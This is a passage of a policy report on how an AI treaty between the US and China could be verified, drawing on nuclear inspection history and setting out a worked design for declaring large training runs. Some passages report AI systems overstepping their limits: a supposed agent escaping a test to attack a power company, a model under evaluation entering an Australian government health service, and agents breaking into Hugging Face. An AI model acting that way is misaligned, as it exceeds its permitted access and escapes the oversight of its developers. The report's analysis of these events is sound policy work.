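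Baker (2023) was more hopeful, concluding in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with certain preparations, verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than the problems nuclear arms control had already overcome. According to Ansari's ratings, much of that preparation had still not been done three years later.

### Can better verification make agreement harder?

Daley argues that the problems of AI verification reinforce one another, so solving one can make another worse. A state fears what a rival could infer from its data, so it restricts access to that data. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid. Better AI speeds up the cycle because the software that finds a prohibited training run in the data can also find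 secrets, including in data the rival stored years earlier.

The transparency-security trade-off is part of this argument, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already applied it to new monitoring technologies. Daley adds the cycle, which he supports with reasoning and examples from nuclear history, but he doesn't show how strong it would be.

The strength matters because such a cycle need not keep growing. If each round of demands is half the size of the one before, the total settles at twice the first demand (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), but if each round is larger than the last, the two sides never settle. Past inspections include examples of both. In Iraq, UNSCOM's investigation of the organisations that guarded Saddam Hussein made the regime more determined to obstruct it. At Votkinsk, the treaty limited how many missile canisters the monitors could open, even when the Americans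 had doubts, and the arrangement ran its full term.

Attestation could set similar limits. If the devices at 100 data centres each sent one yes-or-no answer a month, the rival would receive 1,200 answers a year, and no software could extract more than 1,200 bits of information from them. A power reading every second from just one of those sites would provide more than 31 million numbers a year. Daley objects that even brief reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's work, especially when combined with satellite images or news of whom it was hiring. That is a good reason to send the answers on fixed dates instead of after each training run. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* also recommends investing in such methods to make it less dangerous for a state to prove its compliance to a rival.

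Daley wants monitoring that separates proof of compliance from everything else, and that lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he points out that nobody has shown filterability would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

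His cycle is most convincing for suspected secret sites. These sites will have no attestation device to give a yes-or-no answer, so inspectors have to go in, and a state that refuses them looks guilty. The cycle should be easier to control at declared data centres if the treaty fixes what the devices report and makes it hard for either side to demand more.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

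Earlier missions suggest five technical conditions for an agreement that reassures rivals. How far frontier AI meets them depends on what the agreement covers.

| Condition | Large declared data centres | Models and small-scale research |
|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Present | Absent, because models are easy to copy and much research needs only one server |
| A limit on what a state can hide | Partly present, if a register accounts for nearly all advanced chips | Absent |
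| Distinguishability | Partly present, if the rule bans undeclared runs and not particular purposes | Partly present, because tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't rule one out |
| Protected secrets | Partly present, with attestation still some years away | Partly present, if automated reviews report only violations |
| Outside intelligence | Present, from satellites and power use | Partly present, mainly from informants |

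## Whether the leading AI states would accept and support inspection

Inspectors can use satellites and power readings from outside a country, but they need its government's permission for nearly everything else. Permission from the United States and China matters most, and both governments would have to see some benefit in letting inspectors in. If either refused, someone would need a way to pressure it. Inspectors would still depend on governments and companies for experts and information.

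### What rivals gain and what a leader gives up

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in Shanghai and breaks into an American power company. Washington would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack, and a prompt message from Beijing could prevent a terrible mistake. According to War on the Rocks (2026), Washington and Beijing came close to war that spring, during the American military operation against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that turned out to be false.

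Governments can warn each other without allowing inspections. Accepting inspectors means giving up some secrecy and, if the agreement limits development, perhaps the chance of a decisive lead. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

An invented example shows how much a government's decision depends on whether it expects to win. Suppose that, to a government, a lasting lead in AI is worth 100, losing the race is worth 0, an inspected agreement that shares the benefits is worth 50, and a disaster is worth −200. A government that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning will prefer the agreement only if it puts the risk of disaster from racing above about 11 per cent (from 80(1 − r) − 200r < 50, where r is that risk). A government that thinks it has an even chance of winning would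 prefer the agreement at any risk above zero.

Both governments may think they are ahead. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Private estimates may be less confident than these public statements. But if both sides do expect to win, both could refuse an agreement that at least one would later wish it had signed.

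### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). China confirmed that month that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

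On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two sides gave different accounts of what they had agreed:

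| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents | Continued dialogue on risks and benefits, joint work against misuse, and AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans always involved in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | More coordination against safety risks, and AI always under human control |

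It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but no report of a separate session had appeared by late November, so whether the exchange took place seems to depend on whether their conversation counts.

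Neither summit produced any verification, and the governments have not said how they would monitor compliance. Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview, and it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Inspectors would struggle to verify the military understanding, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation without reading it may leave the same record as one who considers each carefully.

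War on the Rocks classifies the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Public statements about the US-China channel do not specify who would staff it, what counts as a serious incident or what the other side should do after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

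Confidence-building measures have occasionally led to inspections. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. In Stockholm in 1986, the same states each agreed to admit up to three inspections a year of their military activities, without a right to refuse. The Soviet Union had never accepted this before, and the INF Treaty followed a year later. So the AI dialogue could be a first step towards inspection, but the Stockholm agreement came only after eleven years and a change of Soviet leader. Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a successor to the Stockholm agreement.

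### Have the incidents of 2026 worked as a shock?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and many people hope that a smaller scare will lead to a similar agreement on AI. There were several such scares in 2026. In June, an OpenAI model under evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. In July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed similar incidents of its own.

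These incidents cannot have started the US-China dialogue, because China had already confirmed it in May, but they may have influenced what the two sides discussed. The Americans proposed the incident channel two months after the Hugging Face attack, and governments would be expected to want a way to report accidents after one had happened. But the channel would also be useful against criminals and terrorists, so the timing only suggests a link.

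Trump's position has changed less than it seems. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The next day he announced the joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are consistent if he objects to a worldwide body but not to a deal between two leaders. His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections and he was under pressure over technology outages at home, which could explain his interest in guardrails without the July incidents.

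The incidents so far have been a weaker shock than Cuba or Hiroshima. They caused no known deaths, and the best-documented ones happened at American companies. A Chinese official could conclude that the Americans should test more carefully and still see no reason to open Chinese data centres. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes with military AI will recur until a catastrophe forces everyone to reconsider. He would prefer governments to work out now how such a mistake could start or escalate a war. Such early work would be valuable for inspection too, since governments would have little time to design anything after a catastrophe.

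### Consent from countries that can refuse

Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war and the Security Council was at first united against it. No victor can impose terms on the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Council, and either could withdraw from an agreement.

The United States and China have both admitted international inspectors on terms acceptable to them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require nuclear-armed states to accept IAEA safeguards, but each country volunteered a list of civilian plants from which the agency can choose which to inspect. These inspections revealed nothing that mattered much to either country's security. The Chemical Weapons Convention was more demanding, and in 1998 Congress passed a law that cut back what the United States had accepted. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national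 security, a right the treaty does not give, and it forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. An AI treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and it would open to inspectors facilities that Republicans and Democrats both consider vital to American power.

War on the Rocks observes that China's government treats AI as a matter of the Communist Party's security as well as the nation's. This might give China another reason to object, because inspectors in a Chinese data centre could come close to systems for censorship or surveillance. Beijing could be as protective of these as Saddam Hussein was of his palaces, though attestation would ease the problem at declared sites.

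American companies have offered more than their government has. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company while it develops its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

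Embedded evaluators could be very useful to a future oversight body. They would learn which logs matter and how to protect a company's methods, and some of them could become the body's first inspectors. They would also be present before a model's release, when the incidents of 2026 happened. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement once the evaluators find something inconvenient. The accord is not legally enforceable either, and no Chinese company signed it.

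Even if a company consents to inspection, its government could still block it. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so a company might need a licence to admit an international inspector. Washington allowed something similar for an ally in late 2024, when British and American government institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. That is a useful precedent for inspectors from friendly countries, but it is little guide to whether Washington would accept inspectors from China.

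### Pressure on a country that refuses

The Security Council can order every UN member to stop trading with a country, as it did with Iraq. Sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the Council cannot impose them on the United States or China. It might still act against a smaller country that hid a large data centre if the United States and China both wanted it to.

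Control of the chip supply does not depend on the Council. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries. Before the new rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* notes that the effect will depend on how thoroughly Washington enforces the rules.

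If these estimates are right, American rules could affect roughly two-fifths of China's advanced compute. That is a lot of leverage, but using it to obtain inspections would be difficult for several reasons.

China can retaliate by restricting its exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. On 24 November it extended a pause in its restrictions on sales to the United States. It had threatened countermeasures over the chip rules a week earlier, so it seems to be waiting rather than conceding.

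China is also trying to reduce its dependence on American chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few while China builds its own supply. Trump himself has said that China would make its own chips if Americans refused to sell them.

Belfield's proposal would reward certified countries with the best chips, but Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. China would have little reason to admit inspectors if it expected US chip restrictions to continue regardless. The promise to lift sanctions on Iraq stopped working as an incentive in much the same way after Albright's statement in 1997. Washington could not fully use the restrictions both to keep China behind and to get inspectors in, so it would have to choose between those aims.

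Other countries would also struggle to use the chip supply to press the United States to accept inspection. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory use their place in the supply chain to demand it of American companies, but both rely on American military protection. Meanwhile, the United States is organising suppliers on its own terms. On 15 November it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign.

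Market access is a better way to pressure American companies. The European Union could make inspection a condition of selling frontier AI services in Europe, and the companies would lose a lot of business by staying away. This would work less well on Chinese companies that let anyone download their models for free. Washington might also retaliate with tariffs.

Each government can therefore hurt the other but cannot force it to accept inspectors. Their situation is closer to the INF Treaty than to Iraq, and a reciprocal AI agreement could likewise rest on each side's power to expel the other's inspectors. Both countries would have to want the agreement, though neither would have to win a contest over chips and minerals.

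### What states did with the findings on Iran

Even a body with access and credible findings cannot decide how governments respond. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, compared with a few hundred when the sanctions began. The sanctions hurt Iran's economy and helped bring it to negotiations, but for seven years they did not stop the programme.

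In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. He objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles, among other things, and that its limits would expire, so no inspection report could have resolved his objections. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

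On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations the previous November, which suggests that the finding did not cause the strikes. The finding was mostly about uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran had never properly explained the traces, which came largely from work that ended in the early 2000s. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

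The strikes also made inspection harder. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July and accused it of helping to prepare the attack. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In September Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 agreement to restore UN sanctions, but China and Russia refused to recognise them.

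The United States left the agreement despite a finding that Iran was complying, and governments did not respond jointly when Iran was found in breach. Inspections still kept the 2015 limits credible while they lasted and gave the European governments grounds for restoring sanctions. But a country considering AI inspections has reason to worry that its list of declared sites will be used to choose targets. Nuclear weapons would make an attack on American or Chinese data centres far riskier than one on Iran. Smaller countries have no such protection and might want the treaty to prohibit parties from attacking declared sites. India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement covering nuclear installations since 1991, and exchange lists of them every January.

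A treaty could also specify in advance the first responses to a breach, such as a halt to the training run or a suspension of chip deliveries. Members would then argue about whether the evidence was good enough instead of inventing a penalty each time. They could still ignore the treaty, as the history of the Iran agreement shows, but they would have to do so openly.

### Who would supply experts and information?

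UNSCOM could borrow chemical weapons experts from governments because governments employed them. An AI oversight body would have to recruit from the companies it inspected, from embedded evaluators or from government testing institutes. Inspection teams would probably also need to include both American and Chinese experts, because neither government would believe a report written only by the other's citizens.

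Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a modest beginning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with sharing non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even this. The United States tightened its chip rules in November during a spying scandal at Nvidia that China calls a smear, so this is a bad time to propose letting Chinese experts into American data centres.

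The intelligence that states gave inspectors would also be lopsided. American agencies would tell inspectors about a suspicious site in China, but not about one in Nevada. China would do the reverse. A body that relied on such tips would know most about whichever country had the weaker spies, and would look biased even if every tip was true. The IAEA had this problem with Iran, where some of its most important leads came from an archive that Israeli agents had stolen from Tehran in 2018. Inspectors confirmed several of the leads with their own samples, but Iran kept treating the inquiry as Israel's work.

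A chip register would help because chip factories would report sales to American and Chinese buyers on the same form. It would not cover chips that China makes for itself unless China reported them too.

### Duties without authority

Countries without frontier AI might have to report chip imports and admit inspectors to any large data centre on their soil, while having very little say over rules set by the United States and China. Something similar is already happening without a treaty, since the American rules of 16 November affect data centres in countries that had no part in writing them.

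For the first few years, most countries would have almost nothing to declare. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an agreement with a threshold for training runs would put the heaviest burden on the strongest countries. But the body would have to lower its threshold as algorithms improved, which would bring more and more ordinary data centres under inspection.

Another reply is that countries without frontier companies need protection from AI systems built elsewhere. Australia had no control over how OpenAI tested its models, yet one of those models entered an Australian government service. An incident like that gives Australia a reason to want inspections in California and strengthens the case for giving it a vote on how strict they should be.

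Voting rules are the hardest part to settle. Elected members hold most of the seats on the IAEA's board, so countries without advanced nuclear technology can have real influence. The United States and China may refuse to let a similar majority decide who inspects their data centres. As a compromise, all members could vote on the budget and on help with testing, but finding a country in breach would also require the support of most of the countries under regular inspection. A country with enough allies in that group could then prevent a quick finding against it.

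An oversight body would also have to offer poorer countries something they could not get elsewhere. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. A country that can already get models and training from China has little reason to accept inspections in return for a vague promise of access.

If the agreement begins with Trump's guardrails for "the two of us", other governments will have to respond to a text they did not write. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way, with a draft that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in 1967. In the negotiations that followed, countries without nuclear weapons secured a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and a limit of 25 years on the treaty's first term. Nearly every country eventually joined, although many still complain that the nuclear powers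 have not kept that commitment. Governments responding to an AI agreement could also ask for a fixed first term, and for a promise of access to AI services that is specific enough to check.

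## A worked design for declaring and checking large training runs

Suppose the US and Chinese governments wanted only advance warning of each other's very large training runs. Each would declare every run above a compute threshold before it started, and a joint secretariat would check that neither had left one out. Daley builds his argument about verification around a similar agreement. He considers warning weaker than a limit on what AI can do, but still useful, because both sides could carry on developing their systems. The figures in the design below are illustrative, and negotiators would have to replace them.

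The body should promise to check only what its inspectors can observe, which is mainly large clusters of chips. So the secretariat would not approve models, test their safety or restrict research. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had already trained the models behind the agents involved. To prevent attacks like that, governments would need other measures, such as the containment standards that scientists asked for in October.

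The design also bases membership on principle. The body would start with the United States and China and add other countries that host enough chips for a large training run.

The threshold should count all the training a model has had, including the training of any earlier model it was built from. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to just below the threshold, stop, and train it further a month later. The IAEA offers a useful precedent by distinguishing abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a bomb's worth of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up.

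### The size of run worth detecting

Let the threshold be 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk. Suppose that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, that it achieves 40 per cent of this in practice, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips needed is then

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000

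A developer using newer, faster chips would need fewer of them. The same run could also take 8,000 chips about a year, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. Inspectors should therefore look for total chip time, here about 2.9 million chip-days, and not just for buildings above a certain size.

The IAEA's equivalent is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and it allows for losses in manufacturing. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium.

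An AI body could also plan its inspections around such a figure, but it couldn't keep the same one for decades, as the IAEA has with the uranium figures it published in 1980. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites research estimating that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a developer could match the original 32,000-chip run with about 11,000 chips after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimated that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

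Lowering the threshold would be expensive. Moore calculates that if the IAEA halved its figure for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which makes any change sensitive among the governments that pay. By the same reasoning, an AI body might have to triple its work every year to keep up. If each reduction needed a new agreement, either power could block it to save money or trouble. The treaty should therefore lower the threshold threefold each year automatically, unless both powers agree to stop.

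This schedule also limits how long the design can last. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and think one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. After three years, a run worth detecting might fit into a data centre too small to find reliably. A first term of three years would make governments reconsider the method before it stopped working.

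### How soon inspectors must find it

The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly it must detect a diversion. It estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a bomb: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency reasons that detection should take about as long as this conversion, assuming the state has already made and tested the bomb's other parts. Its traditional goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is much longer than the agency's estimate for plutonium metal, so in practice it has accepted some risk of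 detecting a diversion too late.

For AI, the corresponding time is the length of the training run. Inspectors who arrive after the run ends will find a finished model, which the developer may already have copied elsewhere. Quarterly visits would be barely frequent enough for a 90-day run and too infrequent for a site that could finish in 29 days. Every declared site would therefore report its chip use monthly, and inspectors would visit a random sample of sites each quarter. The reports would rely on operators' logs and power readings until better hardware checks were ready.

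### How many sites to visit

Suppose that the parties have declared 50 sites and two of them are secretly training models above the threshold. Inspectors visit 20 sites at random each quarter. The chance that they visit at least one of the two is

1 − (30 × 29)/(50 × 49) ≈ 0.64

But an inspector can visit the right building and miss the breach. If each visit to a site with a breach uncovers it 70 per cent of the time, the chance of detection falls to about 0.48. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of visits.

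| Sites visited, out of 50 | Chance of detection if visits never fail | Chance if each visit works 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 48% |
| 30 | 84% | 67% |
| 40 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 | 100% | 91% |

If only one site were in breach, 20 visits would have just a 28 per cent chance of finding it. These figures cover only declared sites. To look for secret ones, the body would also need a chip register and information from intelligence agencies.

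A cheaper way to improve the odds than adding visits is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, as Scher (2025) described in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups with little contact between them. An operator that only served customers could therefore accept slow cables, which inspectors could seal. If 30 of the 50 sites did this, the inspectors could spend their 20 visits on the other 20 sites and catch two breaches there 91 per cent of the time. Better methods of distributed training could eventually make slow cables ineffective, which is another reason to review the agreement after three years.

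### Three inspections or seven

Governments cannot calculate whether a 48 per cent chance of detection is enough. The IAEA sets detection probabilities as planning targets and admits that it cannot provide absolute assurance. An even chance of detection might deter a government with a lot to lose, but it would do little to reassure a rival that feared a single secret run could be decisive.

The superpowers faced the same choice in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, and each visit would also give them a chance to spy.

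In an invented example, 40 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three visits have about a 34 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven have about a 64 per cent chance. Seismology could not settle which chance was good enough, so Daley treats both three and seven visits as political judgments. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so compromising on five visits might not have saved the ban.

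The number of AI visits would also be a political choice. The secretariat's experts should give negotiators a table like the one above and let them choose a row. If the experts chose the number, a government that disliked it could dismiss it as a technical error, when the real disagreement was about risk.

### What inspectors may see

American monitors at Votkinsk stayed at the gate of the missile factory, which is a precedent for strict limits on access. Monitors at the gate of a data centre would learn too little from its power use, so inspectors would have to go inside, count the chips and read the logs of which chips worked together and for how long.

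Inspectors would not need to see the code, the training data or the model. To check that a log was accurate, they could pick a few hours at random and watch the operator repeat that part of the work on its own machines. Before leaving, they would show the operator everything they had recorded. The secretariat would keep the logs and send governments only its findings.

### Pay and independence

Twenty visits a quarter make 80 a year. If each takes four inspectors ten working days, including preparation and the report, the body needs 3,200 working days a year, or about 16 full-time inspectors. At $500,000 each, the lowest figure that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for senior engineers at frontier companies, their salaries would total $8 million a year. IAEA pay is a poor guide because it would not attract such engineers, but $8 million is still small by the standards of arms control.

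Finding inspectors whom both sides trust will be harder. Their work is counting chips and reading logs, which data-centre engineers can do. These engineers are much more numerous than the people who could lead the development of a frontier model. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the money and computers to develop one. Each team would include at least one American and one Chinese inspector.

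Inspectors could be compromised by the same pressures that companies' own evaluators have faced. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who depend on a company for payment have a conflict of interest, and that those who depend on its invitation must accept its terms. Developers have limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, disagreements soon arose over publishing the evaluators' findings.

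The treaty should therefore settle these points before any inspector arrives. States would pay for the body on a fixed scale, and companies would pay nothing. Each visit would have a guaranteed minimum length, and the secretariat would have the right to publish its findings. The body would employ its inspectors directly, because relying on lent staff had left UNSCOM open to accusations of spying.

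The OPCW may have lost expertise because of its seven-year limit on service, so inspectors in this design would serve renewable five-year terms. The body could bar departing inspectors from working for an AI company for a year, and pay them during that year, to stop them from selling what they had learned. If three inspectors left each year, this would cost $1.5 million a year.

American state laws may help train future inspectors. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and that California has created a way for evaluators to obtain official recognition. An auditor who joined the body would have to give up any industry clients.

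### Deciding on a breach and responding to it

A lottery would choose the sites for routine visits, so these would need no vote. If chip records or power readings showed a discrepancy, the operator would have five days to explain it. If it failed to, inspectors would go in within 24 hours unless a council of the member states voted unanimously to stop them, so the state under suspicion could not block the visit alone.

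The rule that a visit goes ahead by default comes from the chemical weapons treaty, but unlike the treaty, the design doesn't require one state to accuse another first.

The secretariat would report facts and leave governments to decide the consequences. For example, it might find that chips at a named site had carried out about 2 × 10^26 undeclared operations between two dates, but it would not declare a country trustworthy or a model safe. Kalkar and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators of AI products limit their findings to the version and uses they examined.

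The consequences would follow steps agreed in advance, as Daley also suggests. An undeclared run above the threshold would count as a significant breach, but filing a form late would not. After a significant breach, the state would have to halt the run, declare it and accept extra visits for a year. If it refused, the other members could suspend chip deliveries and stop declaring their own runs, a form of reciprocity like that of the INF Treaty. But a government close to a decisive lead might not care about losing its rival's declarations, so the body's main value would be giving that rival time to react.

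### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafts

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, have drafted a much more ambitious agreement. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do it safely. They think this might take decades. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues published the revised version in November 2025.

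| | Worked design | Earlier MIRI draft | Revised MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Declare runs above 10^26 operations | Ban runs above 10^24; report those above 10^22 | The same ban; runs above 10^22 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Council | All members with declared sites | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | The United States and China at first |
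| Visit to a suspicious site | Goes ahead unless the council unanimously stops it | Needs a majority | Needs consensus |
| What rivals learn about declared runs | Findings only | Nothing unless the agency finds a violation | Everything the technical body receives |

These differences start with the purpose. Scher and colleagues think the world can't risk a single breach, so a 48 per cent chance of detection would be useless to them. They would have every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) monitored continuously. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^24 operations needs only about 320 chips for 90 days, so inspectors enforcing a limit that low would have to find fairly small clusters.

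MIRI's technical body would also have far more authority than a secretariat that checks declarations. It could pause a training run, order an operator to switch off chips whose use it could not verify, and decide which research to prohibit. In an emergency, its director could change the compute thresholds immediately, which is faster than a fixed annual reduction. But the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval, and either power could block that approval.

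The revision probably made the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it weakened inspection. Because the new council acts only by consensus, the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection on its own soil. In the earlier draft, eight of the 15 members could have sent inspectors in. The revised text lets each power run its own verification effort, but that mostly means relying on its spies. It also gives both powers all the information the technical body receives, including details of other countries' training runs, so those countries would have good reason to worry about their companies' secrets.

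### The borrowed clauses

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for almost every article. The preamble follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the monitoring of chip factories resembles that of the Votkinsk missile plant, and the challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They think these precedents show that governments can put such clauses into effect, but not that the clauses will work for AI.

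Some of the borrowed clauses suit AI well. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories without settling whether Taiwan is a state. The worked design could also use such an arrangement for its chip register.

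Other precedents are weaker. The draft cites a 1974 treaty as a model for compute limits. The treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after long arguments over how to measure the size of an explosion. Scher and colleagues also say their council emulates the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members and no vetoes, so the comparison fits their earlier draft better.

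In his talk, Scher mentioned the Montreal Protocol, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer. But he added that the market for those gases was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. He is right that an AI agreement would threaten much larger commercial interests, although a yearly market and a company's share value aren't directly comparable.

### The main objections

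Critics can object that the powers would never agree to such a halt. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with confidence-building measures and transparency. They also list the drawbacks of a halt, including the loss of useful AI and of America's lead. The worked design could serve as one of their early steps, though a government that feared a permanent halt might refuse it.

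Verification is a more serious difficulty. Scher called the checks on research one of the plan's weak points and was unsure whether inspectors could find the smaller data centres. The worked design avoids restricting research only by aiming for less. Its threshold falls every year, and after about three years it may no longer be enforceable.

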